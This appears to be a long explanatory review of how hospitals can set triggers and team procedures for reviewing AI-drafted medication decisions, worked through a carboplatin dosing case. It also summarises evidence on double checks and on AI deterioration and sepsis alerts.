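A new tool has no local track record, and neither does a new version of an old one. Pan and colleagues point out that generative AI may behave differently after an update. A hospital could therefore adopt the rule that "a pharmacist independently calculates the first 50 doses that a new tool or version drafts."

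A rule that requires review of only the first 50 drafts tends to end review too early. If one draft in 100 contains a serious error, the chance that 50 drafts contain none is 0.99 to the power of 50, or about 61 percent. The hospital would need to review about 300 drafts for a 95 percent chance that at least one contains such an error, and the pharmacist would still have to notice it. The rule also fails if the vendor updates the model without telling the hospital, because the hospital won't know to restart the count.

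Reviewing a tool's first uses matters most when no clinician would otherwise see its output. AMA's *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (2026), a resolution from the association's section for private practice, mentions a pilot project in Utah under which the company Doctronic gained authority for its AI to renew prescriptions independently. A physician could review the first few hundred renewals by such a tool in each drug class before the AI handled that class alone. Separate counts make sense because good results with blood-pressure tablets are weak evidence of how the tool will handle anticoagulants.

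Reviews of first uses should also resume after a major change. Henry reports that AMA delegates want a similar rule for the AI that health insurers use to review claims. They would require a new audit after any material change to the model, its training data or the relevant guidelines, and at least one full audit a year. A hospital could apply the same schedule to its dosing tools.

Automatic rules cannot use a warning sign that has not been recorded, such as a nurse's observation that the carboplatin patient is passing little urine. A hospital can let the nurse call a review herself: "Any physician, pharmacist or nurse involved in the case may ask for a review, and the order waits until it has taken place."

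This trigger fails when people keep quiet. A junior nurse may hesitate to hold up a senior physician's order, especially if she has only a suspicion, so the rule should require only a concern, not proof. AMA policy also supports giving patients and their caregivers a chance to request an additional review by a licensed clinician when AI has affected medical decisions. The carboplatin patient, for example, might well remember that he had another blood test last week, even if he knows nothing about the Calvert formula.

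### Why the model's confidence is a poor trigger

The need for team review depends on what happens if the AI is wrong, as well as on how likely it is to be right. The model's confidence concerns only that likelihood. Suppose a hospital requires team review only when confidence is below 80 percent, and the AI drafts an anti-nausea tablet with 60 percent confidence and a carboplatin dose with 97 percent. The team would review the tablet but not the chemotherapy.

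An experiment with AI agents shows that confidence can be a poor guide to whether a case needs review. In *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) built a system in which language models act as nurses, physicians and specialists and pass difficult cases up through three levels. Each model rates the risk of a case as low, medium, high or critical, gives its confidence from 0 to 1, explains its reasoning and indicates whether the case should go to a higher level. The system can also request a human clinician.

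The system often flagged cases for human review at higher confidence levels. It had rated most of the cases flagged with a model confidence above 0.90 as high or critical risk. A trigger based only on low confidence would have missed those cases.

The confidence score referred to the risk rating, so a high score meant that the model was sure the case was dangerous. The finding shows that a hospital needs to measure risk separately from confidence, but it does not show that confident models are often wrong. The evidence comes from benchmark cases, and a hospital's tools may behave differently with real patients.

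Confidence scores have another limitation, which matters more for the carboplatin draft. Even an accurate score reflects only the uncertainty in the information the AI used. The AI could report high confidence in 575 mg, and the oncologist could not tell from the score that it had not used a later result.

Low confidence can still be a useful additional trigger. Before relying on it, a hospital should check how often the tool is right in its own clinics at each confidence level the tool reports. But high confidence should never cancel a review required by another trigger.

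### Three decisions compared

The table applies the four dimensions and the tiers to three decisions from invented cases. The tiers come from Pan and colleagues, and the ratings are judgments.

| | Carboplatin draft | AI interaction flag, stable outpatient | AI summary of old laboratory results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of harm | High | Usually moderate, depending on the drugs | Low while nobody acts on it |
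| Irreversibility and time pressure | Hard to reverse; time to check | Usually reversible; time to call a pharmacist | Reversible; no time pressure |
| Uncertainty or conflict | High: the draft uses a GFR of 90, and the latest is 45 | Low if the medication list is complete | Depends on dates and omissions |
| Sensitivity to bias | Some: kidney estimates are less reliable in older or frail patients | Usually low | Usually low |
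| Tier | 0, nondelegable | 2, supervised analysis | 1, assistive |
| Review | Pharmacist's independent calculation and team review | Physician's check, with a pharmacist's help where useful | Clinician's check against the source |

A drug interaction flag needs a second review if the possible harm is high or the flag conflicts with a protocol. An anticoagulant, for example, could change the harm rating considerably. For most other flags on a stable outpatient, a short call to the pharmacist is enough.

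The summary's rating depends on how it is used, even though it looks like the safest of the three. If the oncologist takes the GFR of 90 from an AI summary and puts it into the Calvert formula, any error in that tier 1 task carries into the chemotherapy dose. Pan and colleagues ask clinicians to check whether the results in a summary are still current, and to escalate if they are outdated. A hospital should also treat any figure from a summary as unverified when someone uses it for a tier 0 decision. Otherwise the strict rules for dosing would depend on a much lighter check made earlier.

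### A trigger rule for the carboplatin draft

No single kind of trigger works well enough for the carboplatin draft. The drug list would catch it, but would also flag every other chemotherapy dose. A rule based on confidence would probably miss it, and so would a rule that applied only when the oncologist disagreed.

A hospital can combine the triggers in two steps. First, the name of the drug alone triggers an independent calculation by one pharmacist, which takes a few minutes. The whole team then meets only if a further condition holds. A written rule could read as follows.

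1. This rule applies whenever an AI system has drafted, calculated or changed a carboplatin dose.
2. Before anyone prepares the drug, a pharmacist looks up the latest GFR in the laboratory system and calculates the dose without seeing the AI's draft.
3. The oncologist, the pharmacist and the patient's nurse review the dose before preparation if at least one of these conditions holds:
   - The latest GFR differs by 20 percent or more from the GFR in the draft or from the one used for the previous cycle.
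   - The latest GFR is 45 or lower, or is more than 7 days old.
   - The pharmacist's dose differs from the draft by more than 10 percent.
   - The patient's condition has worsened since the last laboratory results.
   - The oncologist, the pharmacist, the nurse or the patient asks for a review.
4. A high confidence score from the AI does not cancel a review.
5. If waiting would endanger the patient, the oncologist and the pharmacist confirm the dose by telephone, and the team reviews the case on the next working day.

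The 20 percent and the limit of 45 follow the advice of Caires and colleagues. The 7 days and the 10 percent are placeholders that each hospital should replace with its own values. The rule needs no separate trigger for new versions of the tool, because a pharmacist calculates every dose anyway.

The conditions overlap on purpose. If the pharmacist took the GFR from the draft despite the instructions, he would also calculate 575 mg, and comparing the doses would not reveal the error. The software would still detect that the latest GFR differs from the one in the draft. If the laboratory had no newer result, neither comparison would help, but the limit on the age of the GFR would still trigger a review.

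The latest GFR for the oncologist's patient is 45, which is half the figure in the draft and exactly at the limit. Either fact is enough for the software to put the order on hold, which it does before the pharmacist has calculated anything. The oncologist then has to bring in the pharmacist and the nurse.

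## What does each profession check, and how is the review run?

In a team safety review, the pharmacist checks the dose and the numbers it is based on, the nurse checks the patient, and a specialist checks whether the treatment suits the disease. Each should use a separate source and record their view before hearing the others. Hospitals have used double checks for decades, but evidence suggests that a second person who already knows the first person's answer adds little.

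### What each reviewer knows

An oncology pharmacist checks the dose against body size and organ function, looks for interactions and duplicated treatments, and compares the prescription with the protocol, according to *Pharmaceutical Compounding as a Pillar of Personalized Oncology*, a review of how pharmacies tailor cancer drugs to individual patients. Organ function here mainly means that of the kidneys and liver, which clear most drugs from the body. The pharmacist may also notice a prescription the oncologist did not write, such as a painkiller from another clinic that can reduce kidney function.

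Hospitals divide this work differently. *Root cause analysis of safety incidents in antineoplastic use in children* describes a centre in Rio de Janeiro that treats children, where the pharmacist first checks the patient's identity, weight and height, then laboratory results, possible toxicity, disease stage and dose, and finally practical matters such as the diluent. *Chemotherapeutic errors in hospitalised cancer patients* describes a French teaching hospital where the physician gave a signed "green light" after considering the patient's condition and blood results that day. The pharmacist there checked the patient's details, the regimen and any dose adjustment.

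Under the French division of duties, a pharmacist could do his part properly without checking the day's laboratory results, which are left to the physician. That is risky when an AI has drafted the dose, because the physician may have taken the laboratory value from the draft. The written rule for carboplatin addresses this risk by requiring the pharmacist to check the value in the laboratory system.

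The nurse usually has the newest information. ASCO requires staff to assess the patient's functioning, vital signs, allergies, earlier reactions, side effects and pain on every treatment day. In the case study *A Complex Intervention to Minimize Medication Error by Nurses in Intensive Care*, participants also considered it essential to check laboratory values before giving a drug. The nurse knows whether the ward can carry out the order safely, for example whether the patient has a usable vein and whether enough staff are on duty to watch for a reaction. The patient may also tell the nurse about vomiting or self-bought tablets, which the AI can't have taken into account if nobody has entered them in the record.

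Sengul and colleagues report that intensive care nurses in the Istanbul focus groups found AI recommendations useful only if they could question, verify, delay or override them according to the patient's current condition. Being able to delay matters most for drug orders, because a normally correct dose can be wrong for a patient who became ill overnight.

The specialist judges whether the recommendation fits the disease and whether another treatment, or waiting, would be better. This check matters most when the AI has chosen the treatment as well as the dose, because a pharmacist can confirm a correctly calculated dose of the wrong drug. Which specialist to call depends on what is in doubt. The oncologist in the running case already knows the cancer, so a second oncologist would add less than a kidney specialist.

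A little evidence suggests that professions notice different things. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation of giving an opioid, nurses and healthcare assistants were more careful about expiry dates and the right syringe, while physicians were more likely to spot a documented allergy. But different expertise is of little use if people skip the double check, and participants carried out a median of only one of its seven steps. Fewer than half checked the dose.

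### The chemotherapy standards as a model

Chemotherapy has the most developed rules for checks by several people. The table lists who carries out each of ASCO's four verifications for injectable chemotherapy and what they check.

| Verification | When | Who | What they verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Before preparation | Staff approved to prepare or give the drug; no minimum number | Two patient identifiers, drug, dose, route, rate, treatment day and cycle, and the dose calculation with its variables |
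| Second | On preparation | A second licensed clinician approved to prepare the drug | Vials, concentration, volume or weight, diluent, route, and any filters or tubing |
| Third | After preparation and before each administration | At least two approved licensed clinicians, independently | Drug, dose, volume, rate, route, expiry, and the drug's appearance and integrity |
| Fourth | In the patient's presence | At least two approved licensed clinicians, at least one of them on site | Two patient identifiers, drug, dose, rate and duration, route, tubing and pump settings |

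ASCO defines an independent verification as one in which the second person checks the item directly, without relying on having watched the first person or on what the first person says, and the two work at separate times and in separate places. Only the third verification expressly requires independence. One person can do the first verification, which covers the GFR, and the standards don't explicitly require that person to look up the GFR at its source.

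The standards also give organisations some choice over which professions do the checking. They expressly require a licensed pharmacist to verify every injectable chemotherapy order in organisations that treat patients under 18. A hospital that wants a pharmacist to recalculate every AI-drafted dose for adults should therefore write its own rule.

None of the four verifications includes checking whether the treatment is the right one. ASCO's rule on exception orders comes closest to a specialist's check. These orders depart from the standard regimen, for instance by exceeding its dose, and need a supporting reference, authorisation by a second licensed practitioner, or both. The carboplatin draft would probably not count as an exception, because its drug and target AUC are ordinary.

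ASCO added the fourth verification in 2024, partly because pharmacies now often prepare drugs far from where patients receive them, which is sometimes the patient's home. Staff can do some of the checks by video. The standards panel acknowledges that no well-designed study has measured how remote verification affects safety.

Much of the model rests on expert judgment. The panel found 5,248 publications and kept 227 for full review, including 10 randomised trials, but it considered few of them relevant enough. It therefore relied on informal consensus, and it describes many of the standards as a "common sense response" to known sources of error. The standards are a good starting point for team safety review, but their wide acceptance doesn't prove that each check prevents harm.

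### Do double checks reduce errors?

A double check can be independent or primed. In a primed check, the second person already knows the first person's answer, as when a nurse holds up a syringe and says, "Five millilitres, all right?"

The largest body of direct observation comes from children's wards. Westbrook, Li, Raban and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, report on 298 nurses who gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients while researchers watched. The nurses complied very well with rules requiring a double check, but the checks were rarely independent. Compared with single checks, primed checks did not reduce the number or severity of errors. Westbrook and colleagues calculate that each double check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

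These results count against primed checks, but we can learn almost nothing from them about independent checks because the nurses did so few. PCHSS's *Let me double check or maybe let me not*, an article from the lead author's research centre, reports that seven observers with nursing or pharmacy qualifications watched the nurses at work. Results in ordinary practice could be worse, since people tend to follow rules more closely when they are observed.

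However, errors were less frequent and less serious when nurses double-checked a dose that no rule required them to check, according to Patient Safety Learning's summary of the study (2020). These nurses may have asked for a check because something worried them, and so paid closer attention to it. They may also have had more time that day, and an observational study can't easily separate the two explanations.

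Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2020), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, reviewed earlier research and found insufficient evidence that double checks lead to fewer errors or less harm than single checks. In the studies they reviewed, staff carried out between 52 and 97 percent of the required double checks. Only three studies reported whether and how they had distinguished independent checks from primed ones, so the review does not settle the value of independent checks.

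*Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older study that did find fewer errors with double checks, at 2.12 per 1,000 medications compared with 2.98 under single checks. That is a 29 percent reduction, but it amounts to only one fewer error for about every 1,160 doses. If each double check took the 6.4 minutes that Westbrook and colleagues measured, preventing one error would take about 124 hours of checking. This estimate is rough because it combines two quite different studies. Still, that much time is easier to justify for chemotherapy than for a mild painkiller.

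Later work has not settled the matter. *Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units, found that units where a second nurse checked preparation only for high-alert drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors, compared with units where every drug was checked (95 percent confidence interval 2.11 to 18.6). But units with no second check did not clearly report more errors than those that checked every drug, so it is doubtful that the checks explain the difference. Units that look harder for errors may also report more of them. Only one of the 89 units had a pharmacist check the preparation of high-alert drugs.

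*Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* reports a 30 percent lower risk of omitted doses with double checks. An omitted dose is easier to spot than a plausible wrong number, though, because it leaves a visible gap in the chart.

Double checks also fail for practical reasons. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, lists frequent interruptions, high workloads, crowded rooms, the lack of a second nurse, and nurses' belief that the check is unnecessary. It also warns that a signature does not show that the second nurse checked independently or was thinking about the task. A hospital that adopts team safety review will face the same conditions and should expect the same shortcuts unless it gives reviewers time.

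Software can do some of the comparing. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses*, a systematic review, describes two Australian studies in which electronic medication systems modestly but significantly reduced administration errors. ASCO also accepts bar codes and weighing in place of a second person during preparation. This would leave reviewers more time for checks that bar codes can't do, such as whether the GFR used for the order is still accurate.

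### What independence is worth

If two checkers each miss 30 percent of errors and their misses are unrelated, 9 percent of errors (0.3 × 0.3) get past both. If one checker simply copies the other, that rises to 30 percent.

Now suppose that two people sign every order, but half the time the second checker copies the first. In those cases, the second misses every error the first misses, so both miss 30 percent of errors. In the other half, they check independently and both miss 9 percent. The average is 19.5 percent, more than double the figure for independent checks.

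Two checkers who never copy each other may still both miss more than 9 percent of errors, because some errors are hard for everyone. Suppose half of all errors are easy and each checker misses 10 percent of them, while the other half are hard and each checker misses 50 percent. Each checker then misses 30 percent overall, but both miss 1 percent of the easy errors and 25 percent of the hard ones, or 13 percent of all errors. An outdated GFR in a tidy draft is a hard error for anyone who checks only the draft.

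Review catches more errors if the checkers have different strengths. Suppose the pharmacist misses 10 percent of errors in the numbers and 50 percent of errors about the patient's condition, and the nurse does the reverse. If the two kinds of error are equally common, each misses 30 percent overall, but together they miss only 5 percent. This is the best argument for bringing in another profession instead of a second physician. The percentages are invented, and the actual benefit depends on how much the reviewers differ in the errors they miss.

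The calculation also assumes that people check as carefully in pairs as they do alone. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes* cites research suggesting that double checks diffuse responsibility, so that each person relies on the other. If this raised each checker's miss rate from 30 to 55 percent, both would miss about 30 percent of errors, the same share as one careful person checking alone.

### Why reviewers write down a view first

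A reviewer who hears the oncologist say "575 mg looks fine" before writing down his own figure loses some independence. He may adjust his opinion as he listens and never mention his doubts.

The same applies to the AI's answer, since wrong advice misled people in every profession tested in experiments on automation bias. Reviewers should still know that an AI was involved. Yuh and colleagues argue that a team needs to know when a text is machine-generated, because this affects which errors are likely and how much checking the text needs. The request for review can identify the dose as AI-drafted but leave out the number.

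Reviewers can't always form their own judgment before seeing the AI's. The oncologist has usually read the draft already, and pharmacists commonly receive an order with the dose filled in. The software could hide the dose until the pharmacist has entered his own. A specialist judging a long AI-written treatment plan has to read it eventually, but she can first note which treatments she would consider for such a patient. Independent judgment is easiest for the nurse, who can examine the patient without seeing any dose.

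Hospitals may also want a second AI to help with the review. *Large Language Models for Drug-Related Adverse Events in Oncology Pharmacy* (Zitu, Manne and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 19 studies of language models that search clinical text for side effects of cancer treatment. In one comparison, the model found about 95 percent of cases, but only about 15 percent of its flags were correct. None of the 19 studies directly tested whether a model recommended the right action for the severity of a side effect, such as reducing or withholding a dose.

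Zitu and colleagues favour placing such findings, with citations, on the screen where the pharmacist verifies orders. This could help him find a buried note about vomiting, provided he opens the findings after making his own assessment. The AI would search for information and would not count as a reviewer.

The case for having reviewers write down their views first rests on how individuals behave and on the weakness of checks made after seeing an earlier answer, not on trials of team reviews. This takes little effort when the view is a single number, and more when a reviewer has to work through a complicated history.

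### Full review, when there is time

A full review suits a decision that can wait at least an hour. Pan and colleagues leave the details to each hospital. The following is one workable sequence.

1. The software puts the order on hold and tells the reviewers who the patient is, what the treatment is for and which trigger the case met. It leaves out the AI's answer.
2. Each reviewer consults a separate source and writes down a view. The pharmacist gives a dose with the date of every laboratory value he used, the nurse describes the patient's present state, and the specialist says whether the treatment is suitable.
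3. The reviewers compare their notes, and the physician speaks last, so that junior staff don't have to contradict her.
4. They open the AI's draft and find the cause of every difference. They never split the difference, because the midpoint between a right dose and a wrong one is also wrong.
5. If a fact is missing or out of date, someone obtains it before the team goes on.
6. The physician decides, and each reviewer says whether they can carry out their part. The record shows who contributed what.

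The reviewers don't have to meet in person. They can do the first two steps at different times, which brings them closer to ASCO's definition of independence, and the discussion may take only a few minutes. If they still disagree, the hospital needs a separate rule for how to proceed.

### Rapid confirmation, when there are minutes

In the rapid confirmation that Pan and colleagues recommend for urgent cases, each person could report one or two facts they have just checked. Saying "All fine here" is not enough, because the others won't know what the speaker checked.

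In a hypothetical case, an AI drafts a first heparin dose of 6,800 units for a patient with a suspected blood clot in the lung, based on a recorded weight of 85 kilograms and the local protocol of 80 units per kilogram. The physician asks the nurse for today's weight and whether there is any sign of bleeding. The nurse has just weighed the patient at 60 kilograms and sees no bleeding. The pharmacist uses the new weight to calculate a dose of 4,800 units and confirms that the patient has not received another anticoagulant that day.

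The physician should ask "What does he weigh?" rather than "He weighs 85, doesn't he?", because the second question invites a yes. The pharmacist depends on the nurse's figure here, so the two checks are less independent than in a full review, but the team gets an answer within a minute or two.

A spoken confirmation doesn't replace the written order, and a changed chemotherapy dose has to go into the record before anyone prepares the drug.

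### Action first, in an emergency

An emergency may force the physician to act before any review, but it is no reason to trust the AI more. If a patient has a severe allergic reaction during an infusion, the physician can follow the hospital's standard orders, which ASCO requires to be within reach. Colleagues agreed on those orders without time pressure, so they are usually a safer guide than a recommendation the AI has just generated.

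The retrospective review has two parts. As soon as the patient is stable, the pharmacist and the nurse check what the patient received and whether he needs an antidote, another blood test or closer observation. This check can't wait until the next working day, because some harm may still be avoidable.

The team can later review the decision itself. Each reviewer should first see only what the physician knew at the time and write down what they would have done, then learn how the patient fared. People who know a patient died tend to judge the decision more harshly, and a good outcome can make a reckless decision look sound.

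Pan and colleagues warn that clinicians may use an emergency route too often, too rarely or inconsistently, and they call for explicit criteria. A hospital could allow this route only when the physician believes that waiting five minutes for a colleague would probably cause serious harm. The retrospective review should then assess whether that belief was reasonable. Without these limits, busy clinicians could routinely use the emergency route to avoid review.

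### The carboplatin review

The carboplatin order can wait, so it goes to a full review. The request gives the pharmacist and the nurse the patient's name, the drug, the diagnosis and the target AUC of 5. They learn that an AI drafted the dose, but they don't see the dose.

The pharmacist finds the three-day-old GFR of 45 in the laboratory system. He writes down 350 mg and the date of the test. He also finds that another clinic has prescribed the patient an anti-inflammatory painkiller, which can reduce kidney function.

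The nurse sees from the chart that the patient has passed little urine since yesterday, and he tells her that he has been vomiting and has hardly drunk for two days. She writes that he should not have chemotherapy today unless someone can explain these findings.

The oncologist has already read the draft, so her view is the least independent of the three. She writes 575 mg.

When they compare notes, the gap between 575 and 350 is obvious. They open the draft and trace the difference to the old GFR of 90. They also search the rest of the draft for that value, because the AI may have used it for other drugs cleared by the kidneys.

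If the pharmacist alone had reviewed the order, the patient might now receive 350 mg. But the nurse's note gives reason to doubt the GFR of 45 as well, since his kidney function may have worsened in the past three days. If the GFR had fallen to 30, the right dose would be 5 × (30 + 25) = 275 mg, and 350 mg would be 27 percent too high.

The oncologist calls a kidney specialist, who stops the painkiller and orders fluids. He advises measuring GFR directly once the patient is passing urine normally, because a single value is hard to interpret while kidney function is changing. The two physicians discuss switching drugs but keep carboplatin because cisplatin, a closely related drug, is harder on the kidneys. The oncologist judges that the cancer treatment can safely wait two days.

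By then the patient is drinking fluids again and his urine output is back to normal. The repeat test gives a GFR of 45. The pharmacist calculates 350 mg from the new result. A second pharmacist, who took no part in the discussion and has not seen the first calculation, gets the same dose. The nurse confirms that the patient is well enough for treatment, and the kidney specialist has no objection.

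The oncologist discards the AI's draft and orders 350 mg, the correct dose. The second pharmacist's calculation becomes part of ASCO's first verification, and staff carry out the other three verifications as usual, using the new order.

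## What happened when hospitals sent AI warnings to nurse and physician teams?

Some hospitals reported fewer deaths or emergencies after they began using AI warnings to send nurses and physicians to patients who were getting worse, but several randomised trials of similar warnings found no difference. The studies rarely show whether a benefit came from the prediction, the conversation it started or extra staff. None of them tested whether a team catches a wrong AI recommendation.

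### A score built from nurses' charting

Nurses who worry about a patient tend to check him more often and write more in his record, sometimes before his vital signs change. A physician may not notice, because she moves between wards and has little time to read nursing notes. CONCERN (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses) is an early warning system that turns the nurses' extra activity into a risk score.

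Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2021) report in *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* that the model's inputs include how often nurses record vital signs and comment on them, which drugs they withhold or give as needed, how often they write notes, and what the notes contain. The software combines these signals from the previous 12 hours using logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of an event.

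CONCERN displays a coloured icon in the patient list that nurses and physicians already use, and doesn't page anyone. Clicking the icon shows the reasons for the score and how it changed over 72 hours. The researchers set the cut-offs so that 2 to 3 percent of patients would be red and 20 to 25 percent yellow, or about one red patient and six or seven yellow ones on a ward of 30. Rossetti and colleagues consider yellow arguably the most important colour, because the patient is at increased risk but not yet actively deteriorating. Staff had about 30 minutes of training, and the intervention did not require them to hold a meeting or give a particular treatment.

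The trial randomly assigned whole hospital units to show the score or not, because clinicians who move between patients would otherwise have treated people in both groups. NEJM Journal Watch, which summarises medical studies for clinicians, reports that the trial covered 74 units and about 60,000 admissions in two US health systems. In-hospital mortality was 0.55 percent in units with CONCERN and 0.95 percent in the others, a difference of one death per 250 patients.

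The risk of death fell by more than 35 percent and the risk of sepsis by 7.5 percent, according to *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, an announcement from the lead researcher's own institution, Columbia University Irving Medical Center. Patients in the CONCERN units were also about 25 percent more likely to move to intensive care. This may be a good sign. *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*, a review of randomised trials by Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), notes that more transfers can mean staff recognise deterioration earlier.

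Two claims in the announcement need qualifying. The first is that CONCERN shortened the average stay by more than half a day. The researchers published a correction in 2026, and Yin and colleagues give the corrected length-of-stay ratio as 0.96 (95 percent confidence interval 0.93 to 0.99), which would take about six hours off a six-day stay. The second is that the trial showed CONCERN detects deterioration nearly two days earlier than older methods. Rossetti and colleagues had reported a 42-hour lead before the trial, from a comparison with an older score on past records.

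The reduction in mortality of more than a third is the most impressive result in this literature, and perhaps for that reason it needs replicating elsewhere. That is a large effect to expect from an icon in a list. A yellow icon may also prompt a nurse to check the patient more often, and the extra checks may raise the score further. This feedback could help a patient who is really ill, but it would make the score harder to interpret.

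### Screening by remote nurses and a huddle at 65

Kaiser Permanente, a large US health system, had earlier used nurses working remotely to screen AI alerts before ward staff saw them. Its Advance Alert Monitor, described in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (2020), predicts deterioration from the electronic record. Models of this kind can use laboratory tests and the patient's other illnesses as well as vital signs. The screening spared ward staff some false alarms but required remote staff that many hospitals don't have.

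The Kaiser evaluation, one of the largest in the field with a sample of 43,949, found that the system was associated with lower mortality. The groups it compared may have differed in other ways, though, and a large sample does not correct for that. Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, count it among the studies whose comparisons are vulnerable to bias.

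Gallo and colleagues evaluated a different arrangement at Stanford Hospital. The Epic Deterioration Index, a model from the record-system vendor Epic, uses 31 clinical measures to calculate a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. When a patient's score reached 65, the software sent the nurse and physician an alert with instructions to hold a huddle, a short structured meeting with a checklist of possible causes. The workflow required them to consider preventive steps but did not prescribe any.

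*Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients*, the project's protocol, explains that the physicians spent most of the day moving between units with mobile devices, while the nurses mostly stayed in one unit. Each might therefore know something about the patient that the other did not, which gave the hospital a reason to arrange a meeting.

In the hospital's own validation, the alert threshold of 65 had a precision and a recall of 20 percent. Only one in five alerts preceded an escalation in the period the model was meant to predict, and the alerts picked up only one in five of those escalations. Whether staff can tolerate that many false alarms depends partly on how much work each alert creates.

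Gallo and colleagues estimated the effect with a regression discontinuity design. A patient whose score peaks at 64 is much like one whose score peaks at 66, but only the patient at 66 gets a huddle. The researchers fitted one line to the outcomes just below the threshold of 65 and another to those just above it. A jump between the lines at the threshold estimates the effect of the alert and huddle. The study covered 9,938 patients in four general medicine units, of whom 963 were within seven points of the threshold.

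The outcome was a call to the rapid response team (an emergency team that comes to the ward), a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest. At the threshold score of 65, the risk of at least one of these was 10.4 percentage points lower with the intervention (95 percent confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1). The researchers found no clear jump in risk at 65 in data from before the hospital introduced the alerts, which makes it less likely that something else about the score explains the result.

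The interval nearly reaches zero, though, and it includes zero when the analysis adds patients more than nine points from the threshold. The estimated change in deaths was 0.4 points, with an interval from 6.4 points fewer to 5.6 points more. The choice of outcome is another weakness, because clinicians decide when to call the rapid response team. If the huddle has already brought a physician to the bedside, the nurse may not need to make the call, so the outcome can improve even if the patient is no better off.

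The estimate also applies only to patients with scores near 65. A patient with a score of 90 may look so ill that an alert adds nothing. Even if the full effect held for all 771 patients who reached the threshold, about 80 fewer patients would have had an escalation over 22 months.

A later evaluation from Canada shows how much the comparison group matters. Kosmidis, Vlachopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, describe CHARTwatch, a model that alerts staff on general medicine wards and starts a care pathway for high-risk patients. Charge nurses, who coordinate a ward's nurses, also use its risk information when assigning patients. The risk of death outside palliative care was 26 percent lower than in the period before deployment.

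The researchers then compared this change with the change over the same period on specialist wards without alerts. The estimated reduction was 21 percent, but the confidence interval ran from a 50 percent reduction to a 24 percent increase. CHARTwatch may well save lives, but the controlled comparison is too imprecise to show that it does.

### Sepsis alerts

AI warnings for sepsis have had mixed results, even though sepsis should suit them better than deterioration in general. Staff know what to do once they recognise sepsis, and treatment works better when given early.

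COMPOSER, UC San Diego's deep-learning model for predicting sepsis, is the clearest example of a deployed model with a reported benefit. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* describes its introduction in two emergency departments, where the nurse who evaluated a warning also saw the features behind it. Kosmidis and colleagues report that, among 6,217 patients with sepsis, mortality fell by 1.9 percentage points and the share who received the recommended set of early tests and treatments rose by 5 points.

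The study had no comparison hospital without COMPOSER, so the researchers trained a statistical model on the 705 days before deployment and used it to predict what would have happened without the warnings. The model accounts for seasons and existing trends, but not for other changes at about the same time as deployment, such as a training campaign or a change in staffing.

Designers of review triggers could borrow a feature of the COMPOSER model, which marks a case as indeterminate when the patient or the data look unfamiliar, for example because values are missing or wrong (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021, *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*). A dosing tool could likewise withhold a draft dose when data are incomplete, though it would probably not detect an outdated GFR.

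The evidence for TREWS, the system at Johns Hopkins, comes from a larger but weaker comparison. According to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they left it unaddressed. Every patient in this comparison had an alert, so it is more about how quickly clinicians responded than about whether having TREWS helped. Clinicians may also have responded faster on well-staffed shifts or to patients with obvious symptoms, and either factor could affect survival.

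*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that the sepsis warning system TREWS generated 31,591 alerts in two years, about one for every 15 patient encounters. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89 percent of the alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38 percent of those they evaluated. The system detected 82 percent of sepsis cases.

The Epic sepsis model, a separate product from the Deterioration Index, is the standard warning against deploying a model based on the vendor's claims alone. When independent researchers validated it, they found a sensitivity of 33 percent and a positive predictive value of 12 percent, according to the same intensive care review. About seven of every eight alerts were false. The model also missed two of every three patients with sepsis, so even a team that met promptly after every alert would not have met about most of the patients who needed it.

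More rigorous trials have not settled whether these warnings help. Kosmidis and colleagues describe a trial by Scott and colleagues that covered 1,331 visits by children with suspected sepsis to four paediatric emergency departments. The software ran throughout, but staff in each department saw its warnings only after a randomly chosen start date. When staff could see the warnings, 39.0 percent of children received early treatment, compared with 38.9 percent when the warnings were hidden. The warnings also made no material difference to septic shock or the time until antibiotics.

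An earlier trial by Shimabukuro and colleagues had much better results. Its machine-learning system telephoned the charge nurse, who began the standard sepsis evaluation, while the comparison group had the hospital's existing rule-based detector. Mortality was 12.4 percentage points lower in the machine-learning group, and the average stay was 10.3 days, compared with 13.0 in the other group. But the trial had only 142 patients, so if the two groups were of equal size, the difference in mortality was about nine deaths.

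The largest recent sepsis trial, SCREEN, used simple screening rules instead of a learned model. It introduced electronic sepsis alerts on hospital wards in a random order and appeared in JAMA in 2025, according to Critical Care Reviews. When Yin and colleagues added SCREEN to their estimate for rule-based alerts, the odds ratio for death fell from 0.91 to 0.86, which suggests that SCREEN itself favoured the alerts. But the combined interval ran from 0.53 to 1.41, so the estimate doesn't establish that rule-based alerts in general save lives.

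### Was it the prediction, the conversation or the extra staff?

Warnings alone have often achieved little. *Predicting Patient Deterioration*, a review of hospital tools, summarises a 2013 trial by Bailey and colleagues with 19,116 patients. The alerts were highly specific for patients who later died or went to intensive care, but sending them to the nurse manager in real time did not improve outcomes. *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts* tested software that either sent its alerts directly to the rapid response team or hid them. Among the 571 patients, 17.8 percent of those whose alerts went to the team were admitted to intensive care, compared with 18.2 percent of those whose alerts were hidden.

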